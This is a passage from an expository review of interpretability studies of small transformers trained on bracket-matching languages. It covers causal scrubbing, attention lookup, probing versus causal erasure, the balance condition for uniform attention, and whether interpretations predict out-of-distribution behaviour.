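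False explanations can also pass when their errors cancel out. In one of the follow-up's examples, a program has to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is either +1 or −1. It adds them correctly and then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The false explanation says that the program ignores the last entry, so the test replaces that entry at random. A quarter of the time, +1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0. Another quarter of the time, −1 becomes +1 and the error rises to 4. Otherwise the entry stays the same. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers all of the loss. Cancellation is unlikely to have inflated the score of the bracket classifier's explanation, because the classifier's loss is only 0.0003, and swaps can barely improve its answers on some strings to offset damage on others.

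Correlated features are a more serious problem there. Most strings that fail one of the model's checks also fail another, so a slightly wrong description of a head only slightly lowers the share of the loss recovered. The researchers remark that the initial 88 per cent did not indicate that the check of the first bracket was missing. In another run, they fed heads 1.0 and 2.0 the output of head 0.0 on a random string. This should have destroyed the count test, but it still recovered 84 per cent of the loss, compared with 88 per cent when they respected head 0.0's supposed role. The difference is statistically significant, but so small that most of the 88 per cent is not evidence for that role.

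The score can even go up for the wrong reason. The researchers made their claim about head 2.1 more specific by drawing separate parts of its input at each position from separate strings. A more specific claim allows more swaps, which should lower the loss recovered, but it rose from 77 to 84 per cent. They concluded that the improvement was not legitimate, because mixing several strings had diluted the stray signs of imbalance. They suggest letting an adversary choose among the swaps that an explanation allows, so that the explanation is tested against the most damaging ones.

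In a reply to the follow-up, one of the method's authors recommended treating causal scrubbing as a way to derive a strong prediction from an explanation. False explanations sometimes make true predictions, so passing the test proves little, but failing it shows that something in the explanation is wrong. By this standard, the account of the bracket classifier is a good approximation that is false in some details. In a later review of the project, one of the authors wrote that it had mainly contributed negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on very small models and that, in their own tests, an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

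### A model that looks up the top of the stack

Sharma and colleagues studied the task with several bracket types, where counting is not enough. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to predict the next bracket in strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. They mainly measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets, where the model can't rely on the last few symbols. Accuracy was between 98.2 and 100 per cent, depending on the width of the model.

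The first layer spreads its attention widely. In the second layer, at positions where the model needs the matching bracket, the head puts between 0.98 and 0.997 of its weight on the top of the stack, compared with about 0.013 under uniform attention. This attention is almost entirely stack-like, but not every accurate bracket model has this pattern. The roles of the two layers resemble those in Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction.

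To test whether the model depends on this link, the researchers blocked it by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which forced the head to attend elsewhere. They did this in four models trained on harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of up to 18. Accuracy fell by 0.967 on average, to almost zero. Blocking a random link instead lowered accuracy by 0.014.

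Activation patching points to the same step. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then copied activations from the original run into the altered one at the position of the prediction. Copying activations from before the second layer's attention never corrected the prediction, so the type of the matching bracket had not yet reached that position. Patches made after that attention step worked in every case. The paper acknowledges that these later patches had to work, because nothing after that point brings in information from other positions, so the evidence comes from the failure of the earlier patches.

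The mechanism recurred in most of the models the researchers trained. One model trained from a different random start was about as accurate but had its specialised attention in the first layer, and the paper does not explain how it works. In a small experiment with English sentences, the researchers trained four networks of the same design to match a verb to its subject when other nouns stood between them. In three of them, blocking the second layer's link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the information also came through the first layer, so the researchers had to block the link in both layers to get the same result.

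### Readable signals that the model may not use

Sharma and colleagues also trained probes to read the depth at each position and the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. On ordinary strings, the correlation between the probes' readings and the true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Both correlations were lower on longer and deeper strings, but stayed positive.

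The researchers then erased the directions that the probes had found. In the harder models, erasing the depth direction did not change accuracy. Erasing eight of the 64 dimensions, chosen for the information they carry about distance, lowered accuracy by 0.015, whereas erasing eight random dimensions lowered it by 0.485. The loss of distance information coincided with a large drop in accuracy only when they erased 16 or more dimensions. They concluded that the model represents depth and distance but that its predictions don't depend on these directions.

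This seems to conflict with the model's mechanism. To find the top of the stack, the second layer needs information about the nesting, and in Yao and colleagues' construction it compares depths. In an appendix to the paper, the researchers removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys of the second layer's head, where the model decides which bracket to attend to. With 8, 16 and 32 dimensions removed, attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.778, 0.816 and 0.890. Keeping only these directions was also harmful, so the head needs other information too. The researchers infer that the attention mechanism probably does use the readable geometry. The size of the drops is hard to interpret, because the appendix gives no comparison with random directions for this test, and removing random directions from the residual stream did a lot of damage.

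The two results are compatible if the model uses the nesting information to direct the second layer's attention and doesn't need it afterwards. The researchers trained their probes on the final layer's output, after the lookup is over. If they also erased the directions there, as the description suggests, the test could not show whether the lookup had depended on them.

In another of their results, a probe read the type of the bracket on top of the stack perfectly from the residual stream, yet erasing the direction it found did much less damage than blocking the attention link. The model must use this information in the stream, because the stream is the only route from the attention head to the output. Erasing what a probe has found can evidently leave enough information behind for the model to use, so a small effect from erasure doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information.

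Evidence from probes alone is weaker still. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) studied one-layer, four-head networks trained on Dyck-1 and on shuffled versions of it. In a shuffled string, each bracket type must balance separately but different types may cross, so "([)]" is valid. The network only has to count the open brackets of each type. The paper calls these counts stack depths, and its probes do not look for the order of the brackets on a stack.

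Even linear probes can recover the depths accurately from the final layer. Tiwari and colleagues found that control probes trained on randomised labels did no better than chance, and they confirmed that their method finds depth in a transformer whose weights were compiled from a known Dyck-1 program. They do not claim that the trained networks use the depths.

Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tested this on networks of the same design. He erased the direction that mattered most to the depth probe from the final vectors. The share of strings that the network got right at every position fell to nearly zero, while erasing random directions had no effect. That contrast is clear, although this measure somewhat exaggerates the damage, because a network that is right at 90 per cent of positions gets only about 7 per cent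 of 25-symbol strings entirely right.

Singh's conclusion about depth is the opposite of Sharma and colleagues', and the difference between their tasks can explain this. In Singh's task, which uses shuffled strings, a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth for its type is above zero. Any accurate network must therefore separate zero from non-zero depth in its final vector, and a direction that encodes depth is likely to capture this distinction. In Sharma and colleagues' task, depth affects the output directly only at zero and at the maximum. Singh altered only the final vectors and did not rerun the rest of the network, so his result shows that the output depends on a depth signal but not how the network computes it.

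Probes can point to the wrong layer, because a model may not use the information they recover and may use information they miss. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

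### How much of a model an explanation can replace

The classifier and the lookup models show that ordinary training can produce a largely readable mechanism. This extends the existence claim from hand-set weights to trained ones, though only approximately. The account of the classifier recovers 72 to 93 per cent of the loss, depending on its level of detail. The account of the lookup models identifies the link they depend on, but not how the head finds the right bracket. A handful of models is too few to show what training usually produces.

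*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates trained transformers into RASP, a programming language whose basic operations correspond to those of attention and feed-forward layers. One of its examples is a much smaller network, with a single layer, one head and 16 dimensions, that handles one bracket type with a maximum depth of two. The resulting program solves the task perfectly and matches all of the network's predictions, so it can replace the network completely. It uses one attention step, whose weights depend on the current symbol and the symbols it looks back at, then transforms the resulting average and adds up contributions to the scores for the next symbol. Some of the program's operations are tables of numbers, displayed in the paper as heatmaps, and understanding the program requires reading these too. The task is so small that a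 finite-state machine needs only three live states for it, one for each possible depth.

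## Can a model match brackets while its attention shows no sign of it?

In the second layer of Sharma and colleagues' networks, closing brackets attend almost entirely to the top of the stack, so a heatmap of that layer nearly shows how the networks work. Wen and colleagues argue that researchers can't count on finding such a pattern. They prove that a two-layer transformer can predict brackets optimally with a wide range of attention patterns, and they trained accurate networks whose patterns look nothing like a stack. They criticize what they call myopic interpretability, which means drawing conclusions about a network from one part alone, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix.

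### How matched pairs cancel

The proof concerns networks with a "minimal first layer", one whose output vector for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The second layer must then determine which bracket is on top of the stack.

Once a pair of brackets has closed, it does not affect which closing bracket may come next, so the pair should add nothing to the attention output. That output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the two brackets cancel if their value vectors point in opposite directions and the vectors' lengths make up for any difference in attention weight.

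Take the prefix "([]", after which the only legal closing bracket is ")". Let p be the value vector of "(" at depth 1 and r the value vector of "[" at depth 2. Suppose that the last position gives "[" three times as much weight as "]". The pair still cancels if the value vector of "]" is −3r:

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| ( | 0.1 | p | 0.1p |
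| [ | 0.6 | r | 0.6r |
| ] | 0.2 | −3r | −0.6r |

The sum is 0.1p. After layer normalisation only its direction matters, and that direction represents an open "(" at depth 1. The network can predict ")" correctly even though 80 per cent of its attention goes to the irrelevant pair and only 10 per cent to the top of the stack.

When several brackets are open, the sum contains one component for each. In the paper's construction, every combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction. After "([()", the attention output contains the directions for "(" at depth 1 and "[" at depth 2. The feed-forward part gets the current depth, 2, from the last bracket's own vector, so it can pick out "[" as the top of the stack.

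Value vectors don't depend on which position is attending to them. The cancellation therefore works everywhere only if the 3:1 ratio of weights is the same for every closing bracket that looks back at the pair. Because softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, this means that the difference between the two scores must be constant. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition:

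(e_open − e_close)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e_1 − e_2) = 0

Here e_open and e_close are the first layer's vectors for a matching pair, e_1 and e_2 are its vectors for any two closing brackets that could attend to the pair, and W_K and W_Q are the matrices that produce keys and queries. The condition must hold for every bracket type and depth. It doesn't restrict how attention is divided among pairs or how much goes to the top of the stack.

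### Why an optimal network must be balanced

The proof resembles the pumping lemma. According to the lemma, if a finite-state machine accepts a long enough string, some stretch of that string can be repeated any number of times and the machine will still accept the result.

Take a prefix that ends in a closing bracket and still has a bracket open. Insert β copies of some matched pair, which doesn't change the correct prediction. If v is the combined contribution of the original tokens to the attention output and w is the contribution of one inserted pair, layer normalisation gives

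(v + βw) / ‖v + βw‖

If w is not zero, this expression approaches w/‖w‖ as β grows, and the influence of v, which holds the information about the top of the stack, disappears. Suppose v is (1, 0) when "(" is on top and (0, 1) when "[" is on top, and w is (0.1, 0.1). After 1,000 insertions, the normalised vectors are about (0.711, 0.704) and (0.704, 0.711). The feed-forward part is continuous, so its predictions for the two prefixes become almost the same, although the prefixes need different closing brackets. A network that predicts optimally at every length must therefore have w = 0 for every pair.

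For w to be zero, the two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the ratio of their attention weights must be the inverse of the ratio of their lengths. The lengths don't depend on which bracket is the query, so the ratio of the weights can't either, which is the balance condition.

This half of the theorem assumes a minimal first layer, optimal predictions at every length, value vectors that are never zero, and a layer normalisation that rescales even the smallest attention output. The loss is squared error, because reaching the lowest possible cross-entropy would mean giving illegal brackets a probability of exactly zero, which requires infinite weights. The proof of the other half, that a balanced network can predict optimally, constructs a network whose second layer has an unusually deep feed-forward part, with six layers and a width that grows with k²D², where k is the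 number of bracket types and D the maximum depth. The construction requires first-layer vectors that are linearly independent.

The position of the normalisation step also matters. Wen and colleagues normalise the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas a standard GPT layer adds first and normalises the sum. With the standard order, a similar balance condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. Once the closed pairs have cancelled, the remaining attention output shrinks as the string gets longer, and normalising the sum doesn't restore it because the residual stream does not shrink. In practice, both designs learned the task to at least 97 per cent accuracy, with attention patterns that were similarly hard to interpret.

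A second theorem covers networks that are only nearly optimal. On strings of length N, it limits a pair's contribution to a constant divided by N, relative to the size of the attention output on a short reference prefix. But the loss limit is extremely strict, to ensure good predictions even on the rarest strings. The loss must not exceed a small number ε times (q(1 − q)/k²)^N, where q is the probability of an opening bracket and k is the number of bracket types. The theorem also applies only when N is greater than 8D, where D is the maximum depth. For a maximum depth of four, N must be at least 33. With two bracket types and q = 0.5, the factor multiplying ε at that length is 1/16^33, or about 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper's networks trained on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, so the theorem is a reason to measure balance in them but doesn't guarantee that they have it.

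### Uniform attention is enough

The balance condition holds when all attention scores are equal, because the difference between any two of them is zero. Wen and colleagues conclude that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can generate depth-limited bracket strings of any length. It needs a causal mask and a start token, but no positional encoding.

After n brackets, the first layer's average contains the depth divided by n + 1 and the start token's share, 1/(n + 1). Their ratio is the depth. Without the start token, the network couldn't distinguish "(" from "((", because their averages would be the same. The second layer then cancels the closed pairs, and its feed-forward part picks out the open bracket at the current depth.

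Training can find such solutions. When Wen and colleagues fixed all attention scores at zero and trained the other weights, the networks reached over 99 per cent accuracy. As with the counting network for one bracket type, the attention heatmaps show nothing about the brackets, but the constructed network still has a readable mechanism in its value vectors and feed-forward layers.

### What a single weight matrix can reveal

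Another theorem in the paper shows that a sufficiently large transformer with random weight matrices almost certainly contains a close approximation of any given smaller transformer, provided that the smaller one's weights are not too large. Pruning, or setting some of the random weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged, is enough to extract this approximation. The result builds on earlier work on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns useful subnetworks inside large random networks.

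To approximate a transformer with L layers, the random transformer needs 4L somewhat wider layers. In the proof, two random layers imitate each original layer, and pruning makes the other 2L layers pass their input on almost unchanged. These idle layers can be anywhere in the network, so any chosen weight matrix can belong to one of them. One pruning could then make the network match brackets and another could make it compute an unrelated function, with the chosen matrix identical in both. Inspecting that matrix alone would not reveal which function the network computes.

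This doesn't apply to all the matrices together, since they determine the function. The smaller transformer could be hand-built with a readable algorithm, and the pruned network would then carry out nearly the same steps using the random weights that remain. Ordinary training adjusts weights instead of pruning them, so the theorem doesn't show how often trained networks contain such uninformative matrices.

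### Readable patterns can mislead

An attention pattern can also look meaningful when it has nothing to do with the task. If a transformer's output matrix is all zeros, for example, its output doesn't depend on attention. Wen and colleagues found a milder case in networks they had trained to copy bracket strings. In a four-layer network with over 96 per cent accuracy, one layer seemed to attend to closing brackets and another to particular kinds of bracket. Neither pattern helps with copying, which doesn't need attention because the residual stream already carries each symbol to the output at its own position.

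The dispute about whether attention explains predictions began with models of natural language. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to Wen and colleagues, several papers, including Jain and Wallace's, reported negative results on deriving explanations from attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out flaws in some of these papers' experiments and arguments and called for theoretical analysis.

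Wen and colleagues conclude that anyone making a claim about attention must define what they mean by explanation. They count an attention pattern as interpretable only if it is stack-like. This criterion lets them prove precise results, but it also makes uniform attention uninterpretable by definition, even where it is one step of a mechanism that a person can follow.

Studies also disagree about whether heads with readable patterns matter more than others. Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) disabled heads in a language model and found that the most important head in a layer was usually not a readable one. Voita and colleagues (2019) trained a model to work with fewer heads, and most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions. Both findings can be right, because the first study measured a head's importance while the other heads stayed fixed, and the second let them adapt. But the surviving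 heads may have changed too much during this training to be good evidence about the original ones.

### What training produced

The theorems leave open whether ordinary training favours stack-like attention, so Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy on closing brackets, where guessing between the two types would be right half the time. The second layer's attention pattern varied with the random initialisation, and most of the example heatmaps are not stack-like. Adding a positional encoding also changed the patterns, but accuracy was similar with or without one.

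To measure these differences, the researchers compared the attention patterns of pairs of networks on the same string, adding up the squared differences between corresponding weights. The string consisted of four nested pairs of square brackets followed by four nested pairs of round ones. They report averages over 40 random starts for each design:

| Networks compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
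| Standard, with positional encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without positional encoding | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer, fixed in advance | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |

They conclude that different starts lead to very different attention heads, because 2.20 and 2.27 are close to the random baseline. But this measure can exaggerate the differences. If two networks each put all their weight on a single position, they add 2 to the total wherever those positions differ. Two networks could therefore have identical stack-like attention at every position but one and still have a variation of 2. The variation shows that the networks differ, but it doesn't measure how stack-like any of them is. The evidence for that comes from the heatmaps.

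Further experiments used two or three bracket types, maximum depths of four or eight, and a slightly different architecture. In two-layer networks, the second layer's variation was between 7.0 and 9.3, well above the random baseline of 3.33. Variation can exceed the baseline only if the networks' attention is more concentrated than the random patterns, so these networks' attention was quite concentrated, but on different positions in different networks. The first layer's variation was only 0.05 to 0.18. In the three-layer networks, the first layer's variation was at most 0.23, and its attention was close to uniform. A layer that counts depth would have near-uniform attention, but so would many layers that do something else.

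A minimal first layer makes fully stack-like attention impossible, so the low figure of 0.24 is weak evidence about whether training favours it. For example, "()[()" and "[](()" both end in a ")" at depth 1, and both contain a "(" and a "[" that open at depth 1. Of those two opening brackets, the "[" is still open in the first string and the "(" is still open in the second. Stack-like attention would have to score the "[" higher in the first string and the "(" higher in the second. But the scores can depend only on type and depth, so they are the same in both strings. The head would need information about which bracket came later, which a minimal first layer discards, so the standard networks are a fairer test.

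### Training for balance

When Wen and colleagues tested the networks on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, the networks did much worse than on short strings. Among networks with a minimal first layer, larger violations of the balance condition tended to go with lower accuracy on the long strings.

The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss. They placed up to four nested matched pairs in front of a training string and penalised the network if this changed its outputs on the original string. The penalty reduced the violation of balance and improved accuracy on long strings.

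This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that better balance caused the improvement. The penalty directly trains the network to ignore closed pairs at the start of a string and also exposes it to somewhat longer inputs. When the researchers repeated the experiment on prefixes that could end with brackets still open, the penalty still helped, but balance no longer correlated with accuracy on long strings.

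### How far the argument reaches

The balance condition is a readable property of the network, although Wen and colleagues remark in their slides that balanced doesn't mean interpretable. The condition can be stated in one sentence and checked from the first layer's vectors and the second layer's weights, and it helps predict what the network will do. Every optimal network in the class satisfies it, however different their attention patterns are, so inserting a closed pair earlier in the string doesn't change which closing bracket the network ranks highest. The condition is only part of a mechanism, because it doesn't specify how the feed-forward part finds the top of the stack among the open brackets.

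Wen and colleagues point out that larger networks can only have more solutions, since extra layers can pass their input on unchanged, so unreadable attention patterns remain possible. But the theorem's proof that balance is necessary relies on the minimal first layer. If that layer also passes on position, inserting a pair of brackets changes the vectors of later brackets, and the proof no longer works. A larger network might therefore solve the task without being balanced.

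None of this refutes the necessity claim, which is about the whole mechanism. Wen and colleagues say that their findings don't contradict circuit-level research, and that researchers can still understand a particular trained model by studying how its parts work together.

### Why other researchers found stack-like attention

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, reported the stack-like attention that Wen and colleagues mostly did not find. They trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer to predict all the brackets that could legally come next. They counted attention on a string as compatible with a stack if, at the closing brackets that left another bracket open, at least one second-layer head gave its highest weight to the top of the stack. With a start token, the networks' attention was fully compatible on strings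 of the lengths seen in training.

The same paper contains a counterexample. Without a start token, networks trained on two bracket types had almost no compatibility, even on strings of 40 to 50 symbols, where their accuracy was close to perfect. But on strings of 76 to 100 symbols, the networks with a start token got 93 per cent entirely right, compared with 15 per cent for those without. The start token mattered here, but it can't explain the disagreement with Wen and colleagues, who also used one.

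Later work on a larger bracket language again found stack-like attention. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained three networks with one head per layer. The first layer attended broadly and counted depth, and the second used the depth to find the most recent open bracket. When the researchers made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position, the predictions stayed nearly the same, except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the modified network was slightly more accurate than the original. Most of Sharma and colleagues' networks show the same kind of lookup.

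The main differences between the four set-ups are:

| | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Friedman and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket types | 1 to 4 | 2 (3 in some runs) | 20 | 20 (up to 40) |
| Maximum depth | no set limit | 4 (8 in some runs) | 10 | 10 (up to 18) |
| Heads per layer | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector width | 256 | mostly 50 | 32 | 16 to 64 |
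| Second-layer attention | stack-like with a start token | varied, mostly not stack-like | stack-like | stack-like in most runs |

The networks also differed in how they represented position. Wen and colleagues used either no positional encoding or a single number proportional to the position, while Friedman and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues let their networks learn a vector for each position. The training strings had fewer than 28 symbols in Wen and colleagues' experiments, at most 50 in Ebrahimi and colleagues', and an average of 147 in Sharma and colleagues' main experiment.

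The size of the language could explain part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues' construction needs a separate direction for every combination of type and depth. Two types and a depth of four require eight directions, which fit easily into 50 dimensions, but 20 types and a depth of ten require 200, far more than the 32 or 64 dimensions of the later networks. A lookup needs fewer dimensions because it only has to retrieve one bracket. Longer training strings could also favour a lookup, since small errors in cancelling pairs add up as the string grows. Neither explanation fully accounts for the result of Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose networks had 256 dimensions and were trained on fairly short strings with only a few bracket types. Their use of four heads may have mattered, because only one head had to be stack-like.

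None of the four papers tests these explanations by changing one factor at a time between the conflicting set-ups. Ebrahimi and colleagues isolated the effect of the start token, and Wen and colleagues varied the positional encoding and, within a narrow range, the number of bracket types and the depth. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) says it is unclear whether transformers learn algorithms like the hand-written ones in practice, citing Wen and colleagues. A direct test would train one architecture on both the small and the large language, from many random initializations, and measure how much attention each network puts on the top of the stack.

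## Do models that agree on the training data follow the same rule?

The networks in the previous section differ in how they match brackets. Networks can also follow different rules and still be equally accurate on strings like those in training. Redwood's classifier checks both the counts and the order of the brackets, but it could have got every training example right by counting alone if the data had contained no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order.

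Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, left these strings out on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets of one type. Half of the training strings were correctly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The equal-count rule, which ignores order, and the nested rule agree on all of these strings, but not on "())(":

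| String | Depths | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | In training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | yes |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject | yes |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | no |

The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts in the wrong order. Such strings are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. The researchers scored the answers by the nested rule, so a network that rejects all 1,000 strings gets 100 per cent and one that accepts them all gets zero.

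The networks had one, two or three layers and two or four heads per layer. The researchers also varied the weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training. For each of the 18 combinations, they used five random initialisations and three orders of the training data. Every network classified at least 99 per cent of new in-distribution strings correctly.

### Three groups of networks

The networks fell into three groups by their judgements on the out-of-distribution strings. One group accepted nearly all of the strings, as the equal-count rule requires, and another rejected most of them, as the nested rule requires. The third group, of 18 networks, accepted a string if it began with "(" and rejected it if it began with ")". About 55 per cent of the test strings began with ")", so these networks scored about 55 per cent. They gave nearly identical answers on individual strings, so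 they were not guessing, even though their score was close to chance.

These networks can't be using the first-symbol rule to classify familiar strings. The rule accepts every nested string but also half of the unbalanced ones, so it would be right only about 75 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that it comes from a vestigial circuit, a mechanism that helped early in training and was later suppressed on familiar inputs only, though they did not isolate the circuit. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a technique that tends to remove circuits a network no longer needs. Many one-layer networks that ended up with the equal-count rule had also scored about 55 per cent at some stage of training.

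They also see the groups as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, but the results are less clear-cut. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted all 1,000 strings, but only three rejected them all, and only 28 rejected at least 90 per cent. Only 53 per cent of the networks settled on accepting at most 20 per cent or at least 80 per cent of the strings before training ended. The nested rule therefore only approximately describes most networks in the nested group.

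### Depth, weight decay and chance

None of the 90 one-layer networks learned the nested rule. This fits the hand-built counting network described earlier, which needs its second layer to apply that rule. Two-layer networks tended to follow the nested rule, and only 2 per cent scored below 20 per cent. Three-layer networks varied the most, with 20 of the 90 scoring below 10 per cent and 13 scoring at least 90 per cent.

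Weight decay made the networks' behaviour more uniform, favouring the equal-count rule in networks with one or three layers and the nested rule in networks with two. The number of heads made no significant difference. If weight decay favours simple solutions, neither rule is simpler for every transformer.

Changing only the random initialisation or only the order of the training data also often shifted the out-of-distribution score by at least 10 percentage points, and in extreme cases by more than 90. Two networks with the same design, training strings and near-perfect accuracy can therefore give opposite answers to almost every out-of-distribution string. All the LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) trained for comparison scored above 60 per cent.

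Networks that learned the nested rule often converged on it long after they had mastered the familiar strings. Stopping training as soon as accuracy levelled off would therefore produce a different mix of rules across networks, and the difference would not be visible in the accuracy figures.

### Heads that track violations

Li and colleagues then asked whether a network's attention on familiar strings could reveal which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. They examined how each head at the end token, where the network classifies the string, divides its attention among the brackets. They call a position a violation if the string up to and including that position has more closing than opening brackets. In "())(", the third bracket is a violation.

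A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its weights on the violations from its weights on the other brackets. The head may favour either side. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. They found two main types. A violation-detecting head always favours the violations. A sign-matching head favours them only if the last bracket is also a violation, and otherwise favours the other positions:

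| String | Violations | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
|)) | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| )((( | 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
|)( | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent had only the violation-detecting type and 8 per cent had both. None of the hierarchical heads were in the first layer.

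A hierarchical head was a good sign that a network would follow the nested rule. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. The absence of one was less informative, because 32 per cent of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head. This is unsurprising, since Wen and colleagues showed that uniform attention is enough for bracket tasks.

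The researchers also tested predictions on networks they had held out. The score is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nested network above a randomly chosen other network, so 0.5 is chance:

| Predictor | Random networks held out | One combination of depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
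| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When a network is trained with familiar settings, those settings alone predict its rule better than anything inside the network does. The heads become useful for prediction when the settings are new. The random split also makes the heads look more predictive than they are, because a third of the networks have only one layer, and those never have a hierarchical head or learn the nested rule.

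The general statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. They don't measure nesting, yet they predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. Attention on familiar strings evidently contains information about the rule, but using that information doesn't require understanding the pattern.

### What happens without the heads

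To test whether the networks rely on their attention patterns, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. The out-of-distribution score fell in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help carry out the nested rule. It rose in networks with sign-matching heads, which now rejected more of the wrongly ordered strings. The researchers found the same contrast when they changed one head at a time and when they replaced each attention pattern with its average.

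One possible reason is that, in the example "())(", a sign-matching head attends to every bracket except the one that breaks the rule, which could make the network more likely to accept the string. Li and colleagues conjecture that these heads are either a by-product of learning the nested rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. They don't think the heads are left over from early training, because networks trained with weight decay had them more often.

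The contrast depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on out-of-distribution strings, as the researchers did for the result above. When they instead sorted heads by behaviour on familiar strings, as in the main prediction experiment, ablating either type tended to lower the out-of-distribution score. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on out-of-distribution ones. So the evidence that a predictive pattern can work against the rule it predicts comes from heads labelled by their behaviour on out-of-distribution strings. Those labels also predict the nested rule well, but no one could assign them using familiar strings alone.

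On familiar strings, flattening all the attention lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.6 per cent. Across networks, this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. The researchers suggest that networks have backup circuits that work on familiar data and become unreliable on other data. The task may also contribute, since counting is enough to classify every familiar string and needs only uniform attention. A network could lose its check on bracket order and still classify familiar strings correctly. An ablation test on those strings alone would then wrongly suggest that the check didn't matter.

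### The same ambiguity in English questions

The researchers repeated the study with 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into yes/no questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. In every training sentence, the main clause's auxiliary verb was also the first auxiliary, so a model could learn to move either the main auxiliary or the first one. The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the main auxiliary is "does" but the first is "doesn't".

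All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences and differed essentially only in their random seeds, yet they too split into two groups. Fifty-nine models had at least one head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Of those 59, 76 per cent mostly moved the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences, and 85 per cent of all the models that did so had such a head.

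This is a weaker signal than in the bracket task. The figures imply that 53 of the 79 models, or 67 per cent, mostly moved the main auxiliary, so finding the head raises the probability of this behaviour only from 67 to 76 per cent. The pattern is also ambiguous because the main auxiliary always comes first in familiar sentences, so a head that attends to it could be selecting either the main auxiliary or the first one. Ablating these heads changed the out-of-distribution score by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect.

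### Is prediction enough?

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge an interpretation partly by whether it predicts behaviour on unseen inputs, even if the pattern it relies on doesn't cause that behaviour. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, had already challenged the idea that only causal interventions can explain a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance, while editing a single gene can disturb unrelated processes, much as ablating a head may disturb a network. They call their position instrumentalist, meaning that a concept such as "hierarchical structure" belongs in a theory if it helps predict behaviour, whether or not it corresponds to a working part of the network.

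*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that interventions can distinguish cases that correlations cannot, and that interpretability papers often report correlations in causal language. Li and colleagues avoid that mistake, since they don't claim that the heads implement the rule. But the objection still applies to using the heads as a warning sign, because without knowing why a pattern accompanies a rule, we can't know when it will stop doing so.

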